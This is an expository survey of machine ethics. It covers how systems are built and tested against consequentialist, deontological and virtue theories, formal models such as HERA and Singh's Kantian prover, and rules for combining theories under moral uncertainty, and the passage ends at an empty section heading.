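# Evaluating machine ethics against several moral theories at once, and whether virtue ethics can be one of them

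## Machine ethics, moral theories and what it means to test against a theory

Machine ethics is the design and study of computer systems that make moral choices or judgements. A household robot makes such a choice when it drops its task to stop a child from falling down the stairs, and so does a chatbot when it declines to write hate speech. The field got its name and took shape in the 2000s, and most of its early systems were small programs built on formal logic. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan report in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* that the field has recently turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They add that machine ethicists have been slow to take up large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, so researchers outside the field do much of the moral testing of those models.

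The neighbouring field of AI alignment also tries to make AI systems behave well. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, Vishwanath and Slavkovik say the two fields differ in where they get their standards for good behaviour. Machine ethicists mostly take theirs from moral philosophy, while alignment researchers use human values and preferences, which they often collect by asking people.

One way to build a moral machine is to write down principles and have the program apply them, as Singh did when she expressed Kant's ethics in a formal logic of obligation. Another is to have the program learn from labelled examples or from rewards. Delphi learned this way to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States. Explicit principles make behaviour predictable, but no list of rules covers every situation, and some human knowledge may be lost when a programmer turns it into code. A learning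 system doesn't need written rules, but it may learn the wrong lesson from its examples or fail on cases unlike them. Some builders combine the two methods.

If a programmer has written a theory into a system, a tester can read the rules, or use formal verification (a mathematical check that a program meets its specification) to show that the program obeys them. A learned system has no written rules, so the tester has to work from its behaviour and whatever reasons it gives.

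### The three families of theory

A moral theory is a general account of what makes actions right or wrong, or people good or bad. A machine can use one to pick out the facts that matter in a case and then turn those facts into a verdict, which may be "permissible" or "forbidden", a place in a ranking, or a number. Researchers have studied the first step less than the second. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, points out that nobody has a general method for finding the morally relevant features of a new situation, so evaluations cover only the features their designers anticipated.

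Consequentialists judge an action by its outcomes. Utilitarians, the best known of them, hold that the right action is the one that produces the most total welfare. Act utilitarians apply that test to each action separately. Rule utilitarians apply it to rules, so they may approve an action that does less good than an alternative because it follows a rule that does the most good overall. Nearly all the consequentialist machines that Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* were act-utilitarian. Such a machine requires a list of the available actions and the probability and value of each action's possible outcomes. It scores each action, which gives a complete ranking. The inputs are difficult to specify because somebody has to decide how far ahead consequences count, what unit to measure welfare in, and whether one person's gain should be added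 to another's loss at all.

Deontologists judge an action by duties, rights and prohibitions. A deontological machine needs a set of rules and a description of the action that shows which rules apply. It may also need to know what the agent believed and intended. Suppose John means to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work but, being misinformed himself, tells her the truth. As Tolmeijer and colleagues observe, a follower of Kant will still condemn him, whatever the outcome. The verdict is usually yes or no, so if every option breaks some rule, the machine cannot choose between them until somebody has ordered or weighted the rules. A rule-utilitarian program and a deontological one may also contain the same rules and differ only in the justification for them, in which case a tester cannot tell them apart by watching how they act.

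Virtue ethicists start from good character and judge actions by their relation to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) contrasts the three families of moral theory using the case of helping someone in need. A utilitarian will point to the welfare that the help produces, a deontologist to a rule such as the Golden Rule, and a virtue ethicist to the charity or benevolence of helping. All three approve of helping, so easy cases like this reveal little about which theory a system follows. The virtue ethicist needs information about the agent's traits, motives and reasons for acting. A single action rarely supplies this information, and Tolmeijer and colleagues doubt that a series of actions does either, as long as the reasons remain hidden. Virtue ethicists give verdicts such as "generous" or "cowardly", which apply to a person, or to an act as an expression of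 that person's character. These verdicts do not directly yield a number or ranking, and philosophers dispute whether they can guide a choice at all.

Short definitions of virtue ethics in the technical literature do not quite agree. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of moral consistency in language models, defines the morality of an action by how well it fits the virtues of the agent who performs it. Tolmeijer and colleagues also offer a different standard, the dispositions that a virtuous person would have. A miser who for once gives money to a beggar acts as a generous person would, but the gift fits no virtue of his own. A tester would therefore approve of the gift under the second standard but find nothing to credit under the first.

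### How often each theory reached a machine

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched for papers that gave enough detail to build a system whose main purpose was ethical behaviour. They found 49, which two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted by type of theory. The classification has 50 entries because one paper describes two programs, the utilitarian "Jeremy" and the duty-based "W.D.".

| Type of theory | Entries |
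|---|---|
| Deontological | 15 |
| Consequentialist | 9 |
| Particularist (judges case by case, without general principles) | 2 |
| Virtue ethics alone | 0 |
| Hybrid | 12 |
| Configurable (the user supplies the theory) | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 8 |

Virtue ethics appears once, in a 2017 hybrid system by Howard and others that combines it with particularism. The counts are slightly uncertain. The assessors could not agree on four of the papers even after several rounds, and labelled them ambiguous. They also sent their classifications to each system's authors. Of the 18 who replied, six agreed and 12 proposed changes or additional citations, mostly minor. Corrections on that scale would still not make virtue ethics a common choice.

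Tolmeijer and colleagues attribute the gap to the nature of virtue ethics, which concerns the characteristics of agents and is hard to interpret for a particular application, whereas rules are comparatively easy to program. The way computer scientists describe virtue ethics probably doesn't help. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an experiment on models that take in images as well as text, contrasts an "intuitive sensitivity" to each dilemma with the "rigid algorithms" of duty and utility, a description that would lead a programmer to choose duty or utility. Since the survey, a few researchers, including Stenseke, have trained virtue-based agents on small problems.

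### Why anyone would want several theories

Philosophers have no agreed moral theory for engineers to implement. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider letting experts in ethics set the standard for a machine, but note that the experts are sometimes deeply divided on fundamental questions. The public could set the standard instead, but moral opinion differs between cultures, and a single country may split roughly in half, as the United States does over abortion. Agreement would not prove much either, since large parts of the world agreed a century and a half ago that slavery was acceptable. The law provides a firmer standard where it applies, but it does not cover most everyday conduct, including most lies.

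In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) respond by leaving the choice of theories to the stakeholders (owners, regulators or the people affected) who must approve a system before anyone uses it. They expect these stakeholders to favour conflicting theories or to be unsure between them. If the system could use only one theory, its designers would have to settle the disagreement for everyone else.

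A more practical reason to combine theories is that they fail in different situations. If two rules conflict and leave a deontological machine unable to decide, it can break the tie by calculating consequences. Six of the 12 hybrids in the 2020 survey combine deontology and consequentialism, with duties taking priority over consequences. However, the theory that breaks the tie may recommend something that the dominant theory opposes.

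Some writers hold that a machine should not act on its own where people cannot agree on what is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting also has a moral dimension, and that keeping such machines idle forfeits their benefits. They give the example of road accidents that autonomous cars could prevent. A more serious doubt is whether moral disagreement matters much in practice. Ordinary life contains few real dilemmas, and Dennis and colleagues complain that machine ethicists have focused on them while the public wants to know whether a machine has basic moral competence, such as whether a car will drive safely or a medical system will put the patient before a sponsor. The complaint is fair, and it reduces the range of cases in which a second theory changes anything. But where theories disagree, a machine with only one theory still acts on a view that many of the people it affects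 reject.

### Three activities under one name

"Evaluating against several theories" can mean using several theories to choose an action. Kolker and colleagues' planner, for example, compares courses of action by the objections to each one under each theory. The theories are then part of the machine, and the result is a decision.

Testing a system against moral theories can also mean scoring its behaviour by several of them, whether or not the system uses them. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had philosophy specialists score ways out of a dilemma, some written by people and some by language models, on separate deontological, utilitarian and virtue checklists. The checklists had five, four and five items respectively, all different, and Choi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across theories. A model's score of 93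 out of 100 on the deontological checklist and 85 on the utilitarian one does not show that the model is more deontological than utilitarian.

Finally, testing against a theory can mean asking a system to reason within each theory in turn. The tests in *MoReBench* (2025) do this with Kantian ethics, Bentham's utilitarianism, Aristotelian ethics and two theories of moral agreement. They measure theory fidelity, which is how well a system reasons within a theory it has been given, regardless of which theory it would favour unprompted.

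Success at one of these activities is weak evidence of success at another. A model may explain Kant's theory flawlessly when asked but not follow it when it acts. A planner that uses both utilitarian and deontological advice will sometimes have to go against one of them, and it will then score lower on that theory's checklist even though it is working as designed.

Dennis and colleagues also distinguish between judging the moral quality of an option, comparing options, and choosing one. Their example is a chatbot whose user asks for pornographic images of a former partner. The chatbot makes a moral judgement if it retrieves the information that this is wrong, and a moral decision if it refuses. Most tests of language models assess only moral judgement.

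### The Lost Insulin case

A dilemma about two diabetics, Hal and Carla, makes the differences between the theories easy to see. Atkinson and Bench-Capon took it from a debate between Coleman and Christie and brought it into computing in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he gets some soon. Carla keeps insulin in her house, which Hal has no permission to enter. If he breaks in and takes it, he may endanger her life, because she will need it later, but she will be safe if either of them can pay to replace it in time.

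Coleman held that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. Christie answered that Hal would be justified even if he were penniless, since nobody should die because of poverty, and concluded that he cannot be obliged to pay even when he has the money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon found that the answer depends on who has money. If one ranks life above freedom and treats the two people as equals, Hal should take the insulin unless both are penniless, and he must compensate Carla only when he has money and she has none. Because Hal does not know what Carla can afford, they call the taking excusable, though not correct, if it turns out that neither could pay.

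A utilitarian looks at who lives and who dies, and how probably. In a simple version of the case by Kolker and colleagues, a death counts as −10 and Hal's regular delivery is two hours away. If he takes the insulin, both survive with probability 0.6, Hal alone dies with probability 0.15, Carla alone dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. The expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5.

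If he waits, he has a 0.4 chance of surviving each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 0.16 and the expected value is 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Hal should take the insulin.

A deontologist considers whose insulin it is and whether Hal has permission to take it. An absolute rule against breaking the law, which Kolker and colleagues also model, forbids taking the insulin and permits waiting, whatever the probabilities. A deontologist who also recognises a duty to save life has two conflicting rules and needs a way to rank them.

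A virtue ethicist would want to know whether Hal thought of the danger to Carla before he broke in, whether he means to make good her loss, and whether he takes what he needs with regret or with contempt for her. Neither calculation uses this information. Dennis and colleagues also point out that the machine in this example only advises, and that Hal is the one who breaks in or stays at home. A utilitarian can value the outcomes in the same way whoever brings them about, but a virtue ethicist has to decide whose character to judge, Hal's or the machine's.

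## Describing one case so that several theories can judge it

In the Lost Insulin case, each theory used different facts about Hal. If each theory had its own program, with its own account of what happened, and the programs disagreed, nobody could tell whether the theories conflicted or only the accounts did. Some researchers therefore write one formal description of a case, which records the possible actions, their effects, what causes what, what the agent intends and how good or bad each outcome is. Each theory's program uses the parts of this description that it needs.

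### The HERA model

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents a software library for robots that works this way. HERA stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". The library contains several moral principles, partly because people may more readily accept an action that several principles permit, and partly because a robot can hesitate and ask a human when the principles conflict.

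A HERA model has six parts. The table shows them for the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch to send it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one.

| Part | What it records | In the trolley problem |
|---|---|---|
| A | Actions | Throw the switch; refrain |
| C | Possible consequences | The one dies; the five die |
| F | An equation for each consequence | The one dies if the bystander throws the switch; the five die if not |
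| I | What the agent intends by each action | By throwing the switch: that the five do not die |
| u | The value of each action and consequence | The one: −1 dead, +1 alive. The five: −5 dead, +5 alive |
| W | The options, each containing exactly one action | Throw, or refrain |

Every variable is true or false, and no variable can depend on itself, even indirectly, so the program can work out each consequence in turn once the bystander has chosen. The equations cannot represent probabilities, such as the 0.6 probability that Hal and Carla both survive.

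HERA uses a "but-for" test of causation. One thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To apply the test, the program sets the variable for the first thing to false, leaves the other equations unchanged and recalculates.

### Three principles applied to one case

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019; journal version 2020) extended the approach from single actions to plans. A utilitarian program that judged actions one at a time would reject any step that temporarily lowers welfare, even if a much better result depends on it. In their version, u is the value of an action or a fact, and U, the value of a state, is the sum of the values of the facts that hold in it.

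The utilitarian principle permits a plan if the agent could not have reached a better state:

U(final state) ≥ U(s) for every reachable state s.

The do-no-harm principle permits a plan if the plan causes no harm. This means that every fact f that holds at the end and has u(f) < 0 would still hold at the end no matter which of the plan's actions the agent left out.

The doctrine of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology, tolerates harm as a side effect but never as a goal or a means. It permits a plan that meets five conditions:

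1. No action is bad in itself: u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a.
2. At least one goal is good: u(g) > 0 for some goal g.
3. No goal is bad: u(g) ≥ 0 for every goal g.
4. No bad fact is a means to a goal.
5. The result is good on balance: U(final state) > 0.

A fact is a means to a goal if the plan achieves the goal but would fail to achieve it if that fact were deleted from the effects of some of the plan's actions.

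Lindner and colleagues apply these definitions to the trolley problem, where the bystander now pulls a lever, and to a variant where the only way to stop the tram is to push a big man off a footbridge onto the track. The values are those in the table above, and the goal is that the five live. In both versions, acting yields −1 + 5 = 4 and doing nothing yields 1 − 5 = −4. The utilitarian principle therefore permits pulling and pushing, and forbids doing nothing.

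Both plans violate the do-no-harm principle, because the one man dies and would have lived if the bystander had done nothing. Doing nothing satisfies the principle, because the five then die without the bystander having taken any action.

Double effect permits pulling the lever but not pushing the big man. Pulling the lever has a value of 0, the goal is good and the total is 4. The death of the man on the sidetrack is not a means to saving the five, because if one deletes it, the tram still takes the sidetrack and the five still live. If one deletes the big man's death on the track, however, the tram runs on and kills the five, so his death is a means to saving them. Lindner and colleagues also gave pushing a value of −1, so that plan fails the first condition as well as the fourth.

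| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Permitted |
| Do-no-harm | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden |

Some checks take far more computation than others. A program can confirm that no action is bad in itself by reading through the plan once. It may have to consider every combination of omitted actions to confirm do-no-harm, and a plan of 20 actions has more than a million of these. Double effect needs a similar search over deleted effects. The utilitarian check is as hard as planning, because the program has to confirm that the agent could not reach a better state.

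### What the modeller has already decided

The modellers assumed the value of −1 for pushing. Lindner and colleagues also define a deontological principle, which consists of the first double-effect condition alone, and it forbids pushing the man only because of that value. If the value were 0, the principle would permit the push, and the principle doesn't determine which value is right.

A modeller also has to decide whether to attach a value to an act or to its consequence. In an example from the 2017 paper, a care robot lies to the elderly Mr Smith, telling him that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. His health counts as +5, and the modeller can attach a −1 either to his false belief or to the act of lying. Double effect forbids the lie in both versions, because the false belief would be a bad means and the lying would be a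 bad act. The do-no-harm principle, as defined in 2019, forbids the lie only if the −1 is attached to the false belief, since the robot has then caused a harm. If the −1 is attached to the act, the final state contains no harm and the principle permits the lie.

Agreement between principles can come from the encoding too. Another of the 2017 examples is an overloaded boat that will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, which saves the other three. In the model he dies whether they throw him overboard or the boat sinks, so throwing him is not a but-for cause of his death, and double effect and do-no-harm both permit it. The utilitarian principle permits it because it saves three lives. Two of the three principles therefore agree because they share a definition of cause under which the crew do not kill the man. Anyone who thinks they do kill him will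 give this agreement little weight.

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that a person has to build HERA's causal models in advance and that the agent cannot revise them when circumstances change. The 2017 paper partly answers this objection by describing a robot that holds several models at once, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities when it sees people praise or punish something. In one example, the robot can bake a cake or kill three people, and does not know whether people value cakes or deaths. After it sees someone praise a cake, its confidence that baking is permissible rises from 0.5 to 0.8 under double effect but stays at 0.5 under utilitarianism, because killing might be better still. The utilitarian figure rises to 0.8 only after the robot sees someone punish a death. The robot can learn values this way, but a person still has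 to supply the causes and intentions.

### Proving that a reasoner behaves

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, put HERA inside Juno, an agent that runs a smart home. The shared model now also lists the people whom actions can affect, whether each action or consequence is good or bad for them, and the goal of each action. A Kantian program uses these entries and ignores the utilities, while a utilitarian program does the reverse. The Kantian test comes from Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. Kant's rule is that one must never treat a person merely as a means. In the version that Juno uses, anyone whom an action uses as a means must also benefit from one of its goals:

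means(p) → end(p) for every person p.

The two programs sometimes disagree about whether to turn on a games console. When the children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television, the utilitarian program turns the console on to keep them quiet. The Kantian program does not, because the children would serve the parent's goal without benefiting from it. If the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, both programs turn the console on. The Kantian program treats the two cases differently because the model assumes that the children benefit from the parent wrapping presents but not from the parent watching television. Dennis and colleagues concede that one could dispute this assumption.

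Dennis and colleagues then used model checking, a method that explores every possible run of a program, to prove that whenever Juno believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate the house. The proof covers every combination of circumstances in the model, and it succeeded for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent. But the Kantian test can only rule actions out. With that test alone, Juno would be as likely to evacuate the house on a quiet evening as to turn on a light, so they had the utilitarian program choose among the remaining actions. The result is therefore poor evidence that Kantian and utilitarian ethics independently recommend evacuation.

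*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a case in which Juno, applying the doctrine of double effect, failed to evacuate people during a fire. It was dark, so people needed light to find their way out. The model assigned a value of −1 to the lights being on, because they use electricity, and 10 to people's safety. This made the lights a bad means to a good end, which the doctrine forbids. The simplified model in the paper also lists the lights being on as an intended consequence, which breaks the doctrine's ban on intending anything bad. Juno's developers could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards assigning the −1 to the electricity consumed, which is a further effect of the lights and does not help anyone leave. This would remove this obstacle to evacuation without changing the fire or the doctrine.

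Dennis and Fisher disagree with builders who argue that a system with explicit rules needs no further checking once its stakeholders have approved the rules. They say many people would have approved this model without noticing the fault. They recommend proving that the program follows its theory, and separately testing it on scenarios where the right answer is clear, such as a fire. In an earlier project with a robot that followed Asimov's laws, Fisher, Dennis and others proved that the robot would break the law on protecting itself only if every alternative broke a higher law. That proof confirmed how the program ranked the laws, but didn't show that anyone should want a robot with that ranking.

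### Agents that judge one another

A HERA model describes the options of a single agent. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier designed a model that an agent can also use to judge other agents. They wrote it in answer set programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and a solver finds sets of conclusions that fit them. The model has a theory of the good, which labels actions as moral or immoral, and a theory of the right, which decides what to do based on those labels, the agent's desires and what is possible. The labels can be words rather than the numbers that HERA requires.

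In their example, Robin Hood wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, and one of his moral rules approves of generosity to the poor. Paul is the only poor person he knows of. No available action is both moral and something he wants, so he follows the next principle in his ranking and gives to Paul. He then learns that Little John has given to Peter. Robin judges this unethical by his own beliefs, but ethical by Little John's, which are that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Robin applies the same values in both judgements and changes only his description of the facts.

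An agent can also use another agent's moral rules, its principles, or everything at once to check whether that agent has met its own standards. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) later used judging agents as teachers. Several judges, each with its own point of view, assessed the same learning agent as it distributed energy in a simulated power grid, and the learners adapted even when the judges' rules changed. The original model by Cointe and colleagues is coarser than HERA in that it has no degrees of desire or rightness. They also acknowledge that their ethical principles need more exact definitions.

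### A theory that needs a richer logic

HERA's Kantian test concerns the people an action uses. Kant's Formula of Universal Law instead tests whether everyone could act on the same principle. A model of one agent's options cannot express this because it does not include a world in which everyone acts alike. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) therefore uses a logic of obligation, in which O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B, and adds Kant's formula as an axiom. The proof assistant Isabelle then searches for proofs that an action is obligatory, permissible or prohibited.

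Singh's program judges maxims, the principles on which people understand themselves to be acting. A maxim has the form (C, A, G), or "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". An example is "when short of money, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy cash". The test proceeds as follows:

1. A person wills a maxim if, whenever C holds, they do A.
2. The maxim is effective for that person if G comes about exactly when they will it.
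3. The maxim is not universalisable if it stops being effective once everyone wills it.
4. A maxim that is not universalisable is prohibited.

The false promise fails at the third step, since lenders would stop lending if every borrower lied. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard in looking for maxims that defeat their own goals when everyone adopts them. Another reading of Kant prohibits only maxims that would then become impossible to act on. It does not rule out a mother killing her crying children so that she can sleep, because killing remains possible however many people do it. Korsgaard's reading does rule this out, because if all mothers acted this way, she might not have survived her own infancy.

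Because a maxim includes a goal, the program can distinguish a lie from a joke. Both involve knowingly saying something false, but only the liar's goal depends on being believed. Singh adds the assumption that if everyone utters a statement falsely, nobody believes it. Isabelle then proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a program is faithful to Kant, for example that obligations never contradict each other. The new program passed all eight, Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passed two, and the basic logic passed none. Singh used the tests to guide the program's development, so passing them all is less impressive than passing eight unseen tests would be.

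Even with the richer logic, the verdict depends on how the case is encoded. A maxim of lying for easy cash whenever one's name is John Doe passes the test, although it should fail. Singh accepts that the program cannot determine which circumstances are morally relevant, so whoever writes the maxim has to decide. The same difficulty arises when Singh and Cointe and colleagues each encode the dilemma of a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Cointe and colleagues include a plain rule against lying, and their program recommends refusing to answer. Singh follows Korsgaard in assuming that the murderer hides his purpose, so the maxim becomes one of lying to a liar, and the program permits the lie. The program reaches Korsgaard's conclusion without her reasoning, since Singh notes beside the proof that it does not use the common-sense assumptions from her argument, because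 they are too weak to yield a prohibition.

### The facts missing for a judgement of character

Newer systems can describe some things that HERA could not. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, express obligations, prohibitions and permissions directly in answer set programming, which resolves several old paradoxes in the logic of obligation. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) replaces true and false with degrees of truth, for ethical rules that apply only partly. The 2017 HERA paper lists the absence of separate agents as a limitation, and *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) is built around such agents. It draws on T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action must accord with principles that no one affected could reasonably reject, and it uses each agent's values to work out which reasons matter to that agent.

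Judging character requires other facts. HERA records which results an agent intends, but not why the agent wants them. Juno infers even the goals, by counting any system goal that an action brings about as a goal of that action. A maxim in Singh's program includes a purpose, but not whether the person usually acts that way. The program by Cointe and colleagues labels any gift from one agent to another as generous, whatever the giver's reason. None of these models includes the agent's lasting traits, its past conduct or what it feels as it acts. Nor can they show whether the agent would have noticed what mattered in the situation, because the modeller has already picked out the relevant facts.

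## Combining the verdicts of theories that disagree

HERA's principles disagreed about pulling the lever in the trolley problem, but a robot at the lever must either pull it or not. If its designers are sure of one principle, they can ignore the rest. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is about the more common case, in which people aren't sure. In its example, Alice has £20 and can either eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for bed nets that will protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do, but she is morally uncertain because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers, and therefore whether she may eat out.

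Moral uncertainty is different from uncertainty about outcomes. Hal does not know whether Carla will survive if he takes her insulin. Better medical information would help him with that question, but not with whether theft is permissible when a life is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues represent moral uncertainty by giving each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, with all the credences adding up to 1. They call the strength of a theory's reasons for an option the option's choiceworthiness. A rule for combining theories uses the credences and the choiceworthiness of each option to determine which option to choose.

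### One trolley, several rules

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) describes a variant of the trolley problem that shows clearly how the rules differ. The agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit everyone on the main track, in this case five people. The utilitarian values depend on the number of people harmed. The deontological values depend only on harm that the agent causes, and are worse for pushing the man than for diverting the trolley.

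| Theory | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the designers have a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to use only the theory with the highest credence.

In a lexicographic ranking, the designers put the theories in order, and a lower theory matters only where the higher ones leave a tie. This method needs no credences. Kolker and colleagues' planner uses a weak version, in which two theories can share a rank.

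The expected choiceworthiness of an option a is the average of its values, weighted by credence:

EC(a) = Σ Cᵢ × Wᵢ(a),

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ(a) is the value of a under that theory. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

Voting rules treat the theories as an electorate. The Borda Rule needs only rankings. Under each theory, an option scores the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and the rule adds up these scores weighted by credence. Variance voting needs numbers but puts them on a common footing first:

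V(a) = Σ Cᵢ × (Wᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ is the average value of the options under theory i and σᵢ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread.

| Rule | Push | Switch | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | −1 | −2 | −5 | Push |
| Lexicographic, deontology first | −4 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Expected choiceworthiness | −2.2 | −1.6 | −3.0 | Switch |
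| Borda Rule | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | Push |
| Variance voting | 0.04 | 0.39 | −0.43 | Switch |

The Borda Rule does not select the compromise because the two rankings are exact opposites. Switching comes second in both, so it scores zero whatever the credences are.

In a moral parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and they bargain before they vote. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, who take the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, make the delegates believe that an option with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning. If the delegates in this case fail to agree, they expect a 0.6 chance of a push and a 0.4 chance of doing nothing. That lottery is worth −2.6 to the utilitarians and −2.4 to the deontologists. Switching is worth −2 to the utilitarians and −1 to the deontologists, so both sides gain by agreeing to it. With an ordinary majority vote, the utilitarians would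 have no reason to bargain.

### Comparing the scales

Multiplying all the deontological values by ten doesn't change what a deontologist prefers, since nothing in the theory fixes the unit. But expected choiceworthiness becomes −16.6 for pushing, −5.2 for switching and −3 for doing nothing, so the agent does nothing. Dividing the original values by ten gives −0.76, −1.24 and −3, so the agent pushes the man. The choice of unit alone can therefore lead the agent to take any of the three actions.

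There is no agreed way to set a common unit for comparing theories. MacAskill and colleagues compare a theory of rights, which forbids killing one person to save fifty, with utilitarianism, which requires it, and find no intuitive answer to which theory puts more at stake. Even similar theories are hard to compare. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, points out that if one unit of average well-being counts the same as one unit of total well-being, average utilitarianism has almost no influence on most choices, and any other exchange rate looks arbitrary.

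A theory can also dominate because it assigns large numbers to the options. If there are 1,000 people on the main track and the credence in utilitarianism is cut to 0.01, doing nothing has an expected choiceworthiness of −10, against −1.01 for switching. The formula therefore recommends switching, even though the designers consider utilitarianism 99% likely to be false. Some people will welcome this result, because 1,000 lives are a weighty reason even for someone who doubts utilitarianism. But the formula treats a large number of victims and a small unit of measurement the same way. Variance voting, applied to this one choice, removes both effects and recommends doing nothing.

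Avoiding comparisons also causes problems, as Gustafsson shows. Suppose someone divides her credence equally between two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise one of them to 0.6. She will then choose between a moderate option, worth 4 under both theories, and an extreme one, worth 5 under the newly favoured theory and 1 under the other. My Favourite Theory recommends the extreme option whichever theory the argument favours. Before she hears the argument, that plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under either theory, less than the 4 she would get by always choosing the moderate option. Gustafsson argues that the Borda Rule and variance normalisation fail in similar ways. A designer therefore has to accept either an arbitrary exchange rate or some plans that are worse than an alternative under every theory.

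### Theories with voting budgets

Ecoffet and Lehman brought these rules into reinforcement learning in a 2021 machine-learning conference paper. Philosophers had mostly considered single choices, whereas a learning agent takes many small actions whose effects build up. Under their principle of "proportional say", a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the size of the numbers it assigns to actions.

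In their first method, Nash voting, each theory has its own learning program inside the agent, and every program starts with the same budget of votes. At each step, the programs cast votes of any size for or against each action. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory, takes the action with the highest total and deducts the votes from the budgets. Each program learns to vote in the way that best serves its theory over the whole episode.

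The programs learned to vote tactically. In the classic trolley problem, with one decision per episode, both programs used their whole voting budget on that decision, so the theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. The number of people began to matter when an episode contained two trolley problems in a row, because the programs then saved votes in case the second decision was more serious. In the three-option problem above, the agent almost never threw the switch, though it sometimes did when the programs had been trained without information about which theory they were competing against.

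Ecoffet and Lehman's second method, a form of variance voting, prevents tactical voting because the agent calculates the votes directly from each theory's values. The method averages the variance over all the situations the agent meets, so a choice with ten lives at stake still produces a stronger utilitarian vote than a choice with two. This agent did throw the switch when the credences were close, and its decision depended on the number of people on the track.

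It was also sensitive to irrelevant options. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the classic problem, worth −300 to the utilitarian program and −10 to the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but adding it changed many decisions from switching to doing nothing. The large negative value widened the spread of the utilitarian values, which weakened the utilitarian vote on everything else. Nash voting did not have this problem. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that any deterministic voting rule without a dictator must either let irrelevant options change the result or sometimes choose an option that every voter ranks below another.

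The result can also depend on how designers count theories. Suppose that deontology has a credence of 0.4 and utilitarianism 0.6, that each theory's budget equals its credence, and that a vote costs the square of its size. Switching wins the classic trolley problem with 55% of the vote. If designers split deontology into two versions that agree about this case, each with a credence of 0.2, doing nothing wins with 54%. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore gave every theory an equal budget and weighted the votes by credence.

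They trained each variant only once, and where the results never settled they chose the most representative plot by eye. This is weak evidence of how often a method fails, but it does show that the failures occur, and simple arithmetic predicts most of them.

### Theories that only permit or forbid

Both methods require every theory to assign a number to every action. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) objects that Ecoffet and Lehman struggle to compare a utilitarian score with a deontological verdict of "permissible" or "impermissible", and proposes comparing actions by argument instead.

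In the trolley example, if the deontologist says only that pushing and switching are both forbidden, the natural encoding gives each of them −1 and doing nothing 0. With the original credences, expected choiceworthiness is then −1.0 for pushing, −1.6 for switching and −3.0 for doing nothing, so the agent pushes the man. Variance voting gives the same result. Switching was a compromise only because the original deontological values made it less bad than pushing.

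If a prohibition is scored as −1, enough people on the track will also outweigh it. A value of minus infinity would restore the prohibition, but the rule would then control every decision at any credence above zero. Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge in an appendix that a ranking or a lexicographic order may suit some theories better than numbers. They suggest using Borda scores to turn rankings into numbers, and leave more direct methods to future work.

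### Language models as advocates of the theories

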